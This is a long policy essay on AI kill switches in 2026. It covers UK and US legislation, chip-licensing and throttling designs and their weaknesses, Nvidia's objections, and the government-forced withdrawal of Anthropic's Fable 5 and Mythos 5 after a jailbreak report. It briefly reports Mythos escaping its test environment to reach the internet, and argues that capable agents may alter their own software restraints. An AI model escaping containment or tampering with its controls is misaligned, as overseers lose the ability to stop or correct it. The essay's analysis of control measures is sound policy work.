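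MPs who wanted a British kill switch also heard long complaints about foreign ones. Matt Western, a Labour MP, described how Norway and Denmark discovered that somebody could remotely disable hundreds of buses they had imported from China. The objection was to who controlled the switch, and it also applies to data centres. An attacker who gained control of the government's channel for shutdown orders could cause the outage that the power was meant to prevent. The amendment called for secure channels and regular exercises, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

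A-Team Insight recommends narrower controls. An operator could cancel an agent's passwords, block its access to other software, freeze its queue of waiting tasks or cut off the model it relies on, while everything else kept running. This resembles the European rule on trading, which requires a firm to be able to trace each order to its source. The operator has to know in advance where each AI system runs and what depends on it. Otherwise the authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and shutting down unrelated services.

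The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June. Melanie Ward, another Labour supporter, argued that "we must be able to switch off those systems" and that Britain currently could not. She pointed out that even the Trump administration had just cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models on security grounds. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangered national security. He said an order could, for example, make an organisation stop using an AI model and isolate it. Such an order would spare unrelated services in the same data centre, but it would apply only to the organisation that received it, so the power is weaker than the one Sobel wanted.

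Sobel did not force a vote on the amendment. *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Vaz, 2026) lists three divisions, none of them on it, and the Commons passed the Bill without it. By late August peers had tabled their own changes, which appear in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Baroness Kidron wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to be able to apply the rules to a data centre of any size if an incident there would seriously affect the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have to consider the data centre's customers and the essential services connected to it. A minister would need the same information before ordering a shutdown.

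## How campaigners, experts and AI companies responded in April and May

The Future of Life Institute wanted a switch inside the chips, unlike British MPs, who wanted one for data centres. In a statement on 16 April, the day after the broadcast, the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, called Trump "exactly right" and said advanced AI needs "a robust off-switch" so that people never lose control of it.

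Bartiromo had described a different danger, in which criminals control an AI and use it to break into a bank. Aguirre connected the two dangers by treating Mythos as a warning about more capable systems. If companies build those, he argued, "we cannot rely on software-based safety measures alone". He did not explain why software might fail, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) does. An agent needs broad permissions on a computer to be useful, and the software meant to restrain it often runs on the same computer, so a capable enough agent may be able to alter its own restraints. The institute's newsletter, *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster*, gave an example from Anthropic's own safety report, in which Mythos escaped from its test environment, reached the internet and e-mailed the researcher in charge.

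This is a good argument for keeping some controls out of software's reach. It doesn't show that they belong in the chip, because cutting the power is out of software's reach too. Aguirre also wrote that nobody should build highly superhuman AI, so the switch was his second choice.

The Future of Life Institute had been asking the administration for a switch for 13 months. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), sent to the White House science office on 14 March 2025, proposed federal rules requiring developers of large models to build in a mechanism that automatically halts a system when it behaves dangerously and lets only a person restart it. Jason Van Beek, who wrote it, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and framed the idea for the White House under a heading about protecting "the presidency from power loss". Van Beek did not explain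 how the mechanism would recognise dangerous behaviour, which is a hard research problem. In a separate proposal about keeping American AI from adversaries, he asked for chips that stop working unless an authorised server regularly renews their licence.

The institute therefore used Trump's answer to renew an old request. It wrote of his "support" in the statement and reported in the newsletter that he "endorses" a kill switch. PulseAugur's automatic summary of the statement went further, with the headline *Future of Life Institute backs Trump's call for AI hardware kill switch*. The headline credits Trump with Aguirre's proposal, although Trump had not mentioned hardware. The text below it correctly attributes the proposal to Aguirre.

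### How a chip could need a licence to run

A switch that waits for an "off" signal would be useless on a stolen chip, because the thief could keep the chip offline and shield it from radio signals. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission. It would work like this:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero, so it cannot do any work.
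2. The chip generates a long random number and sends it, probably through its owner, to whoever has the authority to issue licences.
3. If that authority approves, it signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result, which is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
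5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. If it reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip stops working.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who took the chip apart would find no secret worth copying.

Petrie would put thousands of small circuits on each chip. Each circuit would carry out these steps independently and control a simple but essential job, such as directing data left or right. If a few of them block the jobs they control, the chip's results are wrong. A thief would have to disable most of them, one at a time, without damaging the logic beside them. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

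In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie had proposed a simpler version that runs in firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip. The licence is a small file that names the chip, states how many clock cycles it may run for and carries a serial number so that the chip can reject a used licence. This version uses security hardware that chips already have, so manufacturers could introduce it sooner, but an attacker might need to defeat only one mechanism instead of thousands. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which compares licences to "temporary passwords", allows for a chip that keeps running at reduced capacity after its licence expires.

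### What a chip licence would not stop

This kill switch could be slow, because the authority can stop a chip only by refusing its next licence and waiting for the allowance to run out. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate users, but a dangerous system could then keep working for days. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours to break into the hardened British test network. Shorter licences would stop a system sooner but make all legitimate users more dependent on an unbroken connection.

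Cutting the power is faster if the authorities know which building a system is in and can reach it. Petrie accepts that direct physical control of data centres is the most straightforward method. A licence is more useful for chips that someone has stolen, smuggled or installed in a country that will not cooperate.

Petrie's design would work poorly against the bank robbers in Bartiromo's question. A criminal could rent time on properly licensed chips, and refusing the licence would also stop any other customers' work on them. Petrie suggests that future licences might permit only particular models to run, but he has not designed that part. The design is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so somebody running a stolen model on a handful might escape it.

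Chips already in use are a bigger gap. They will keep working for years after manufacturers start selling chips with a switch, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity will be outside any such scheme during that time. Chips from any manufacturer that refuses to take part will also be outside it.

Ma and Forzani, who work at Princeton University, think that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic, since it also stops harmless work. They propose slowing the chip down by restricting the fast memory that its processors share. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, making this memory respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of one typical step in producing text by about 80%. The slower response hardly affected the processing of the user's prompt, but reducing the memory's size did affect it. A slowed system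 would either take longer to do harm, which gives people time to investigate, or have to use a weaker model. Slowing a chip is therefore a more proportionate response when nobody is sure whether a system is dangerous. But it would still require new chips, and somebody would need the authority to trigger it.

### Nvidia's objection, and who holds the keys

Licensing makes the authority's secret key a new target. An attacker who stole it could issue unlimited licences and defeat the scheme. An attacker who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips that depended on it, which is arguably worse because it would harm users who had done nothing wrong.

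Nvidia, which designs the chips that Petrie and Aguirre have in mind, had made this objection eight months before Trump's interview. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and pointed out that its chips are also in MRI scanners and air-traffic radar. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip from the US National Security Agency that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found flaws that let outsiders tamper with the system.

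The company also had a commercial motive. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that it published the post in English and Chinese a week after the Chinese government summoned it over an American proposal to track exported chips. Chinese customers were unlikely to want chips that Washington could turn off. This motive is not a reason to dismiss the security argument, which Petrie also takes seriously.

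In the same post, Nvidia rejected the phone comparison that Aguirre would later use. It argued that features for finding or wiping a phone remotely are optional and controlled by the user, whereas a switch in a chip would be permanent and controlled by someone else. Nvidia compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Aguirre used the phone comparison as evidence that engineers can build such a switch, and it supports that point, but it offers no reassurance about who would control the switch.

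Petrie would guard against theft by requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, so that stealing one key would not be enough. Different batches of chips could also have different keys, which would limit the damage from any one theft. He would keep encrypted copies of the keys in several places in case any were destroyed. If the network failed, licences could be sent by satellite or carried to the data centre on a storage device.

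These precautions are sensible, but they conflict with each other. Each extra copy of a key must also be guarded. Each extra signature makes theft harder but lets one more party hold up everyone's licences, unless a majority can overrule it. Thousands of circuits make it hard for a chip's owner to cheat, but they don't protect against abuse by the people who issue the licences. Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure therefore applies much more to the licensing authority than to the chip.

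Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that many states would refuse to let one authority disable their chips remotely. Requiring several countries to agree to a shutdown might make the idea more acceptable, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

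### How far the technology had got in 2026

Ansari put off-switches in a category he defines as "technically plausible but lacks working prototypes". Nine days later, Aguirre said that his institute had built prototypes.

Both statements can be true, because Ansari rated only what people had documented publicly and Aguirre did not describe his prototypes. Aguirre may have meant a demonstration built on the security features of existing chips, which is much easier than adding new circuits to a chip. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes the institute's earlier work with the company Mithril Security on hardware of this general kind, though the stated aims of that project were transparency, traceability and confidentiality rather than shutdown.

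Some of the components already exist. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, checks at startup that its firmware is genuine, and can prove facts about itself to another computer. But Nvidia said in December 2025 that neither it nor anyone else could disable its chips remotely. "There is no kill switch," it said, in a statement that Mujtaba quoted on the hardware news site Wccftech. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years before enough chips have them. On that estimate, if work had begun on the day of Trump's interview, the switch would have come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

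Tracking chips is much closer to being put into practice than stopping them. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Earlier that month Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was possible, although their industry association had called it "potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster also plans a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That would be close to what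 the institute asked for in 2025.

### Ngaire Woods: no simple switch exists

Ngaire Woods, an Oxford scholar of global governance, was far less hopeful about kill switches. In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, published by Project Syndicate on 29 April, she wrote that even Trump had "conceded" there should be one, but that such a simple solution "no longer exists—if it ever did" (Woods, 2026). "Conceded" is a little strong, since it suggests that Trump had resisted the idea, when he accepted it as soon as Bartiromo raised it. Woods linked to the Reuters report, which quoted his answer only as far as "There should be".

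She gave several reasons against a switch in different parts of the essay. She worried about malicious people as well as runaway models. She expected other models to acquire Mythos's abilities, in which case switching off Mythos would not remove the danger. Most governments, unlike China's, do not oversee the data centres where AI runs. Her last reason was that a disease designed with AI as a biological weapon needs no computer to spread once somebody has released it.

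Woods also wrote that little prevents powerful models from falling into the wrong hands, and there was recent evidence for this. Bloomberg had reported on 21 April that outsiders gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced, reportedly by guessing its web address, according to the institute's newsletter. But they were using Anthropic's own copy, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. The case against a switch is much stronger once someone has taken a copy of the model or built an equally capable one.

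Her alternatives were mostly about preparation. She wanted the G20 countries to set up expert groups on cyberattacks and biological threats immediately, without the United States or China if necessary. The groups would meet regularly before any crisis. Her model was the G7, whose finance officials respond to crises faster because they already know one another. The experts would then devise a system for companies, researchers and governments to report dangers quickly, like the one the World Health Organization uses for epidemics. She admitted that the WHO's system is flawed, but it has helped scientists identify dangerous viruses.

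She also wanted national laws requiring independent auditors to check that a model met basic safety standards before it went on the market, as governments require for toys and cars. Developers would have to test whether a model deceives its testers, disclose problems that appear after release, and block outputs that could help someone make a biological weapon.

The spread of models weakens some of these proposals too. Someone who has a copy of a model can often remove its safeguards, and an auditor in London or Washington has no power over a developer who ignores the law. Still, governments could start on everything in her list straight away, which they could not do with a switch in every chip.

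Woods did not mention Aguirre or chips, and the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Woods asked what governments could do about an attack in the near future, while Aguirre asked how people could keep control of later systems much more capable than Mythos. No general off-switch existed in April 2026, as Woods said, and it may be possible to build one, as Aguirre said.

Woods and Aguirre differ over whether the opportunity has passed. Woods's "no longer" implies that control is lost once the abilities have spread. Aguirre was relying on the fact that the most capable models still need advanced chips, which very few companies make. Which of them is right depends largely on how many chips a dangerous model needs. Withholding licences could eventually stop an attacker who needs thousands, but not one who can manage with a few old ones. Ansari's paper gives some support to Woods. He lists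 more efficient algorithms among the main threats to any control that works through chips, and he warns that chipmaking may not stay this concentrated for much longer than it would take to develop the switches.

### Trump's allies ask for approval before release

In a letter to Trump that spring, more than 60 of his allies urged the government to intervene earlier, with mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models before release. Steve Bannon, who worked in the White House in Trump's first term, signed it, as did the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The signatories compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and attacked the "unelected elites" who run AI companies.

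Approval before release would address one of Woods's problems, because an official could block a model before the public got a copy. A kill switch would be for dangers the official missed. But approval would have changed little about Mythos, which Anthropic had already held back, and it would not prevent the theft of a model stored on the company's own computers.

Axios presented the letter as a challenge to the administration's light regulation of AI and did not connect it with the interview. The letter is better evidence of what Trump's supporters wanted than of how they reacted to his remark. They were asking for much more than he had agreed to. Axios reported that even the officials who favoured testing models had backed away from the idea that the government should approve them.

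### The scholars on NPR

By mid-May, some commentators saw the interview as part of a wider change in the administration's language. On 14 May, Shivaram interviewed two scholars for the American broadcaster NPR in *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that "safety had become a bad word" and was now "front and center again", which he called "a dramatic reversal from just a year ago". Polls showed that Americans had become more sceptical of AI, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Joe Biden, thought the administration wanted voters to see it dealing with their concerns before the midterms.

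Chan was right that the administration's language had changed. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance had mocked the "safetyism" of Biden and the Europeans, and the administration had removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. Now Bessent was promising on Fox News to "make sure that things stay safe". Policy had changed much less, as the White House was considering an executive order but had not issued one, and Shivaram saw no sign that Congress would act soon. Nelson's explanation is plausible for a planned campaign of reassurance, but it doesn't explain the kill switch remark well, since Trump did not raise the subject and dropped it within a sentence.

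Neither scholar's quoted comments were about a kill switch, and the phrase does not appear in NPR's report. The transcript instead quotes Trump as saying "there should be regulations on AI". He had said "There should be" in reply to a question about safeguards and a kill switch, and neither he nor Bartiromo used the word "regulations". Shivaram said "quote" on air, and the contractor who typed the transcript in a hurry may have put the closing quotation mark three words too late. Even so, a listener would have thought that Trump had backed regulation in general, a much larger commitment for a president who had spent the previous year fighting it.

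### What the AI companies were talking about

A search found no direct reply from Anthropic to Trump's remark. Coverage of the remark quotes no reply from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia, although a thorough search of those companies' own statements might find one. The companies had little reason to reply, because Trump had not proposed anything they would have to obey.

Anthropic's many comments about Mythos that week were not a response to Trump's remarks. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told a conference on 13 April, the day before Trump recorded the interview, that the world must "get ready" for AI with hacking abilities like those of Mythos, as Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported. Clark also confirmed that the company had briefed the administration on Mythos and would do the same for its next models, though briefing officials does not give them the power to turn a model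 off. "The government has to know about this stuff," he said, according to the Australian site Cyber Daily.

Two days after the broadcast, an official said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, would meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. She planned to ask him about Mythos and its effects on national security and the economy, according to Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. Shivaram later reported that they had met. The meeting showed more official interest in the model than Trump had shown on television, but there is no evidence that his answer prompted it.

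Anthropic did use the words "kill switch" later in April, in its legal dispute with the Pentagon. It told a court that it had no such switch for its Claude models once they were running on classified military networks, according to torre.news' *Anthropic issues military AI ‘kill switch’ warning* (2026). The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic could still control them. The filing was not a response to Trump, and Anthropic had a strong reason to deny having a switch because it was accused of having too much power over its customer. But if the denial was accurate, an American company was already unable to turn off some copies of its own models.

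## May and June: Trump's orders and India's fear of being cut off

A week after Kyle Chan spoke on NPR of "a dramatic reversal", Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI security. The White House had invited technology executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony on 21 May, but Trump called it off a few hours beforehand because he did not like what he saw in the text, according to *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he refused to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

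Trump had brought up the same lead in April, in the same sentence as "There should be". Mentioning it then only changed the subject, but in May it was his reason for not acting, even though the order would have required very little of AI companies. Anyone who had taken the April answer as a turn towards regulation now had to explain why he balked at a voluntary scheme.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked for a Democratic-led Senate committee, blamed rival factions in the administration. She called testing the most capable models before release a "reasonable idea" but saw a real risk that slow government checks would hold developers back. If she was right about the factions, Trump's three words on television were weak evidence of which one would win.

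### How NPR recalled the April answer

On 22 May, Shivaram (2026) told NPR listeners in *Trump cancels AI executive order signing* that Trump had said on Fox News "there should be regulations around AI". Trump was speaking on Fox Business, and he said only "There should be" in answer to Bartiromo's questions about safeguards and a kill switch.

Shivaram probably understood Trump to mean "regulations", since she used the word again this time in a paraphrase. Its appearance in NPR's 14 May transcript alone could have been a typist's error.

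The difference mattered that week because safeguards can be voluntary, and the White House was trying to write voluntary ones. A listener could easily have concluded that Trump was breaking a promise to regulate, but he had never made one. Shivaram's overall judgement was sounder. She said the White House was not "doing a full 180" and that Trump still wanted a very light touch. She also cited a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

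### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed an order "nearly identical" to the draft he had rejected 12 days earlier, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). His objection in May therefore can't have been very strong.

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives no official the power to shut down an AI system and does not require developers to be able to shut one down. Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

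Trump also specified that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory system of licences, permits or clearance before release. His allies had asked for government approval in their letter that spring, and he turned them down.

The order is more practical about the danger that Bartiromo had described. Trump wanted small banks, rural hospitals and local utilities to get better security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The administration later launched it as GOLD EAGLE, and Consumer Finance Monitor saw it as a sign that the administration preferred voluntary partnerships to new regulation.

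AI agents come up only once in the order, in a section on crime, where Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to take data unlawfully. Prosecution is a sensible response to bank robbers, but prosecutors can act only after an attack, once the attacker has been found. A kill switch would be meant to stop the agent while it was still running.

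These measures loosely fit the phrase "some safeguards", but they don't fit "regulations" and are unrelated to a kill switch.

### A memorandum against suppliers' switches

Three days later, on Friday 5 June, Trump signed a memo intended to stop companies from switching AI off. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) described it as "banning vendors from pulling the plug".

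The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade, block or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

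Trump gave his reasons in the opening section, where he blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and said he wanted a supply chain that nobody could cut off during a conflict. A unit that relies on a model to sort intelligence during an operation is harmed about as much if the manufacturer turns the model off as if an enemy does.

The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but the company's quarrel with the Pentagon is the likely background. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traced the quarrel to a contract. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A supplier that objects to some uses of its product might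 be tempted to switch it off, although Anthropic had told a court in April that it could not do this on classified networks.

The rule covers the ability to disable a system as well as the act, which makes it hard to satisfy by contract alone. A contract can forbid a company to turn off a model running on its own servers, but it can't make the company unable to do so. The military would need its own copy of the model to ensure that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) repeats the strict version, that no entity "can" disable such a system without prior approval.

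The rule also creates a safety risk. If a developer discovers that a model it has sold to the military behaves dangerously in some rare situation, it would need official approval before disabling the model, and probably before making a substantial repair. The government may still stop its own AI, and the memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Giving the government the final say is consistent with what Trump said in April, since he never said who should hold the switch.

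### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

A week after the memorandum, the government forced Anthropic to turn off a commercial model. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

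Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links with China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

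Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

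The two sides describe Friday morning differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came without any earlier sign that the government saw a threat. From then on the order of events is clearer (all times are Eastern):

- At 1 p.m. the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source at the company.
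- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a written directive, by the company's own account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.
- By about 10 p.m. users everywhere had lost access.

Many later accounts merged these steps. *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, a report by India's NDTV, placed the 90-minute deadline after the directive, but the deadline came in the earlier phone call, and Anthropic let it pass. The models went offline about nine hours after the call and more than four and a half hours after the letter.

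Lutnick's letter banned only foreigners from using the models. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access counts as exporting even if the foreigner is in California, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

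The shutdown looked like the kill switch Trump had agreed to in April, since the government had ended public use of a model within a day because of what hackers might do with it. But neither side accused the model of acting on its own, and the letter restricted access by users' nationality rather than by what they were doing. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access.

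Anthropic also disputed the danger, saying the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, agreed that the response was "way out of line" with the findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the problem. Later tests support Anthropic on the technical point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so others could repeat them.

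Ten days earlier, Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing under one part of his order, but Lutnick was relying on older export law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that this law was never designed for models that people use over the internet and that Lutnick's letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration. One person called that "a de-facto licensing regime".

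By mid-June, those who had seen the administration moving towards control of AI had proved partly right, though it had acted through an emergency letter to one company. Anthropic objected more to the method than to the government having such power. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

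#### Effects on users, and the return of access

NDTV described the withdrawal as a blow to millions of users and thousands of businesses, and Anthropic wrote of a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Neither gave an example of a company that had to stop work. Fable had been out for less than four days, hardly long enough for a bank or a hospital to build much on it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. The next day, the Indian newspaper The Hindu BusinessLine found "no direct impact yet" in India, according to a summary of its report, *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026). But Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, told NDTV that it was "an operational shock" and that teams had lost access overnight. His firm sells protection against disruption, so he had some interest in saying so, but he was surely right that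 customers had no warning and could not appeal.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described as an 18-day absence.

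The Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests from programmers. Much of this resembles the voluntary framework of 2 June, but it is harder to call voluntary because Anthropic agreed to it while its best product was off the market.

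### "Kill switch" as Washington's power over other countries

In April, Indian ministers met banks to discuss how Mythos might affect the banks. By late June, Indian officials were in Washington asking whether India could count on continued access to such models. Seth (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that India raised its concerns about the AI "kill switch" on the sidelines of a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that is building AI supply chains without China.

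S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's information technology ministry, led the delegation. In his quoted remarks he spoke of access being "cut off" and of "abrupt cut-offs", so "kill switch" may well have been the newspaper's phrase. Either way, the term now covered three quite different powers:

| What "kill switch" means | Who uses it | Why | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous system | Its operator, its developer or a government | The system is doing harm or is about to | Bartiromo's question about AI agents |
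| A supplier disabling its product | The company that provides the model | A fault, or a dispute with the customer | What Trump's June memorandum bars in military systems |
| A state cutting off foreign users | A government, usually by an order to the supplier | National security or foreign policy | Lutnick's directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

On 12 June the three were hard to tell apart, because officials spoke of danger, Anthropic did the disabling, and a rule about foreigners caused it. But people who fear a dangerous system want a switch that works quickly, while those who fear being cut off want to be sure that nobody far away can use one.

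Trump complained in the military memorandum that relying on one vendor is dangerous because the supply may stop in a conflict. Indian executives said almost the same about relying on American AI a week later. Manoj Dhanda, who runs the Indian cloud company Utho, argued that India could keep all its data at home and still not control whether its technology would work the next morning. He told Bhushan (2026), in *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*, that any country that does not own its AI "rents it. And rent can be cancelled." President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada also criticised the ban and warned against relying too much on American technology, according to *US Assures India Over AI ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ Expands*, a summary of Seth's article by a Mexican university's Observatorio Global UDLAP.

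### What the United States promised India

Krishnan met Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, on 24 June. The next day Krishnan told reporters that the Americans had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance."

This is a fairly weak promise. Krishnan reported it himself, and his "I think" suggests he had nothing in writing. "Once it is provided" leaves Washington free to withhold the next model altogether. When he spoke, Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone, and less than two weeks had passed since the government did what he now said it had ruled out.

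Some Indian headlines made the assurance sound much firmer. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), a page that collects coverage, lists one from The Financial Express about "a massive AI guarantee" and one from NDTV Profit in which India "secures" a guarantee. ThePrint was more careful and wrote that the US "assures trusted partners access". Coverage had also made Trump's "There should be" sound stronger than it was, though in this case readers could at least find Krishnan's full sentence quoted elsewhere.

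Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*, summarized a joint statement that 35 countries signed at the summit. They promised to seek a "pro-growth" regulatory environment, encourage investment and widen access to computing power. Patel mentioned no pledge against cutting anyone off. Helberg said the future of AI would depend on who built first, not who regulated first, which contrasts with the "regulations" that NPR had attributed to Trump a month earlier.

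Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reported that Krishnan said it was "not yet time" for more regulation, although India would regulate if the need arose. He wanted predictability. India hoped to build models such as Claude into its public digital systems, and he argued that it could not do that if they might become unavailable overnight, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

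On 30 June, hours before the controls ended, Indian government sources told ANI that the United States was still working out its approvals and wanted some restrictions before models went into wide use. Helberg favoured a gradual release to trusted partners, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). A review before release would make sudden withdrawals less likely, because officials could raise objections before customers depended on a model. It would also let Washington decide who got the model and when.

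### Build, download or buy from several suppliers

Indian business leaders were arguing about alternatives within days of the withdrawal. The investor T. V. Mohandas Pai wanted the government to set aside 500 billion rupees for AI and other advanced technology. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year.

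Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, was just as angry at Washington but thought such sums would be wasted. He estimated that a country needs more than $100 billion to compete at the frontier, and that even with the money India could not buy enough chips, because the United States restricts those too. He wanted Indian organisations to use smaller models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download, and asked, "Why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?"

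Vembu's suggestion is the cheapest protection against a cut-off. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the supplier or a foreign government decides. Anthropic's tests gave him some support, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. But that task was easy, and Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at harder ones.

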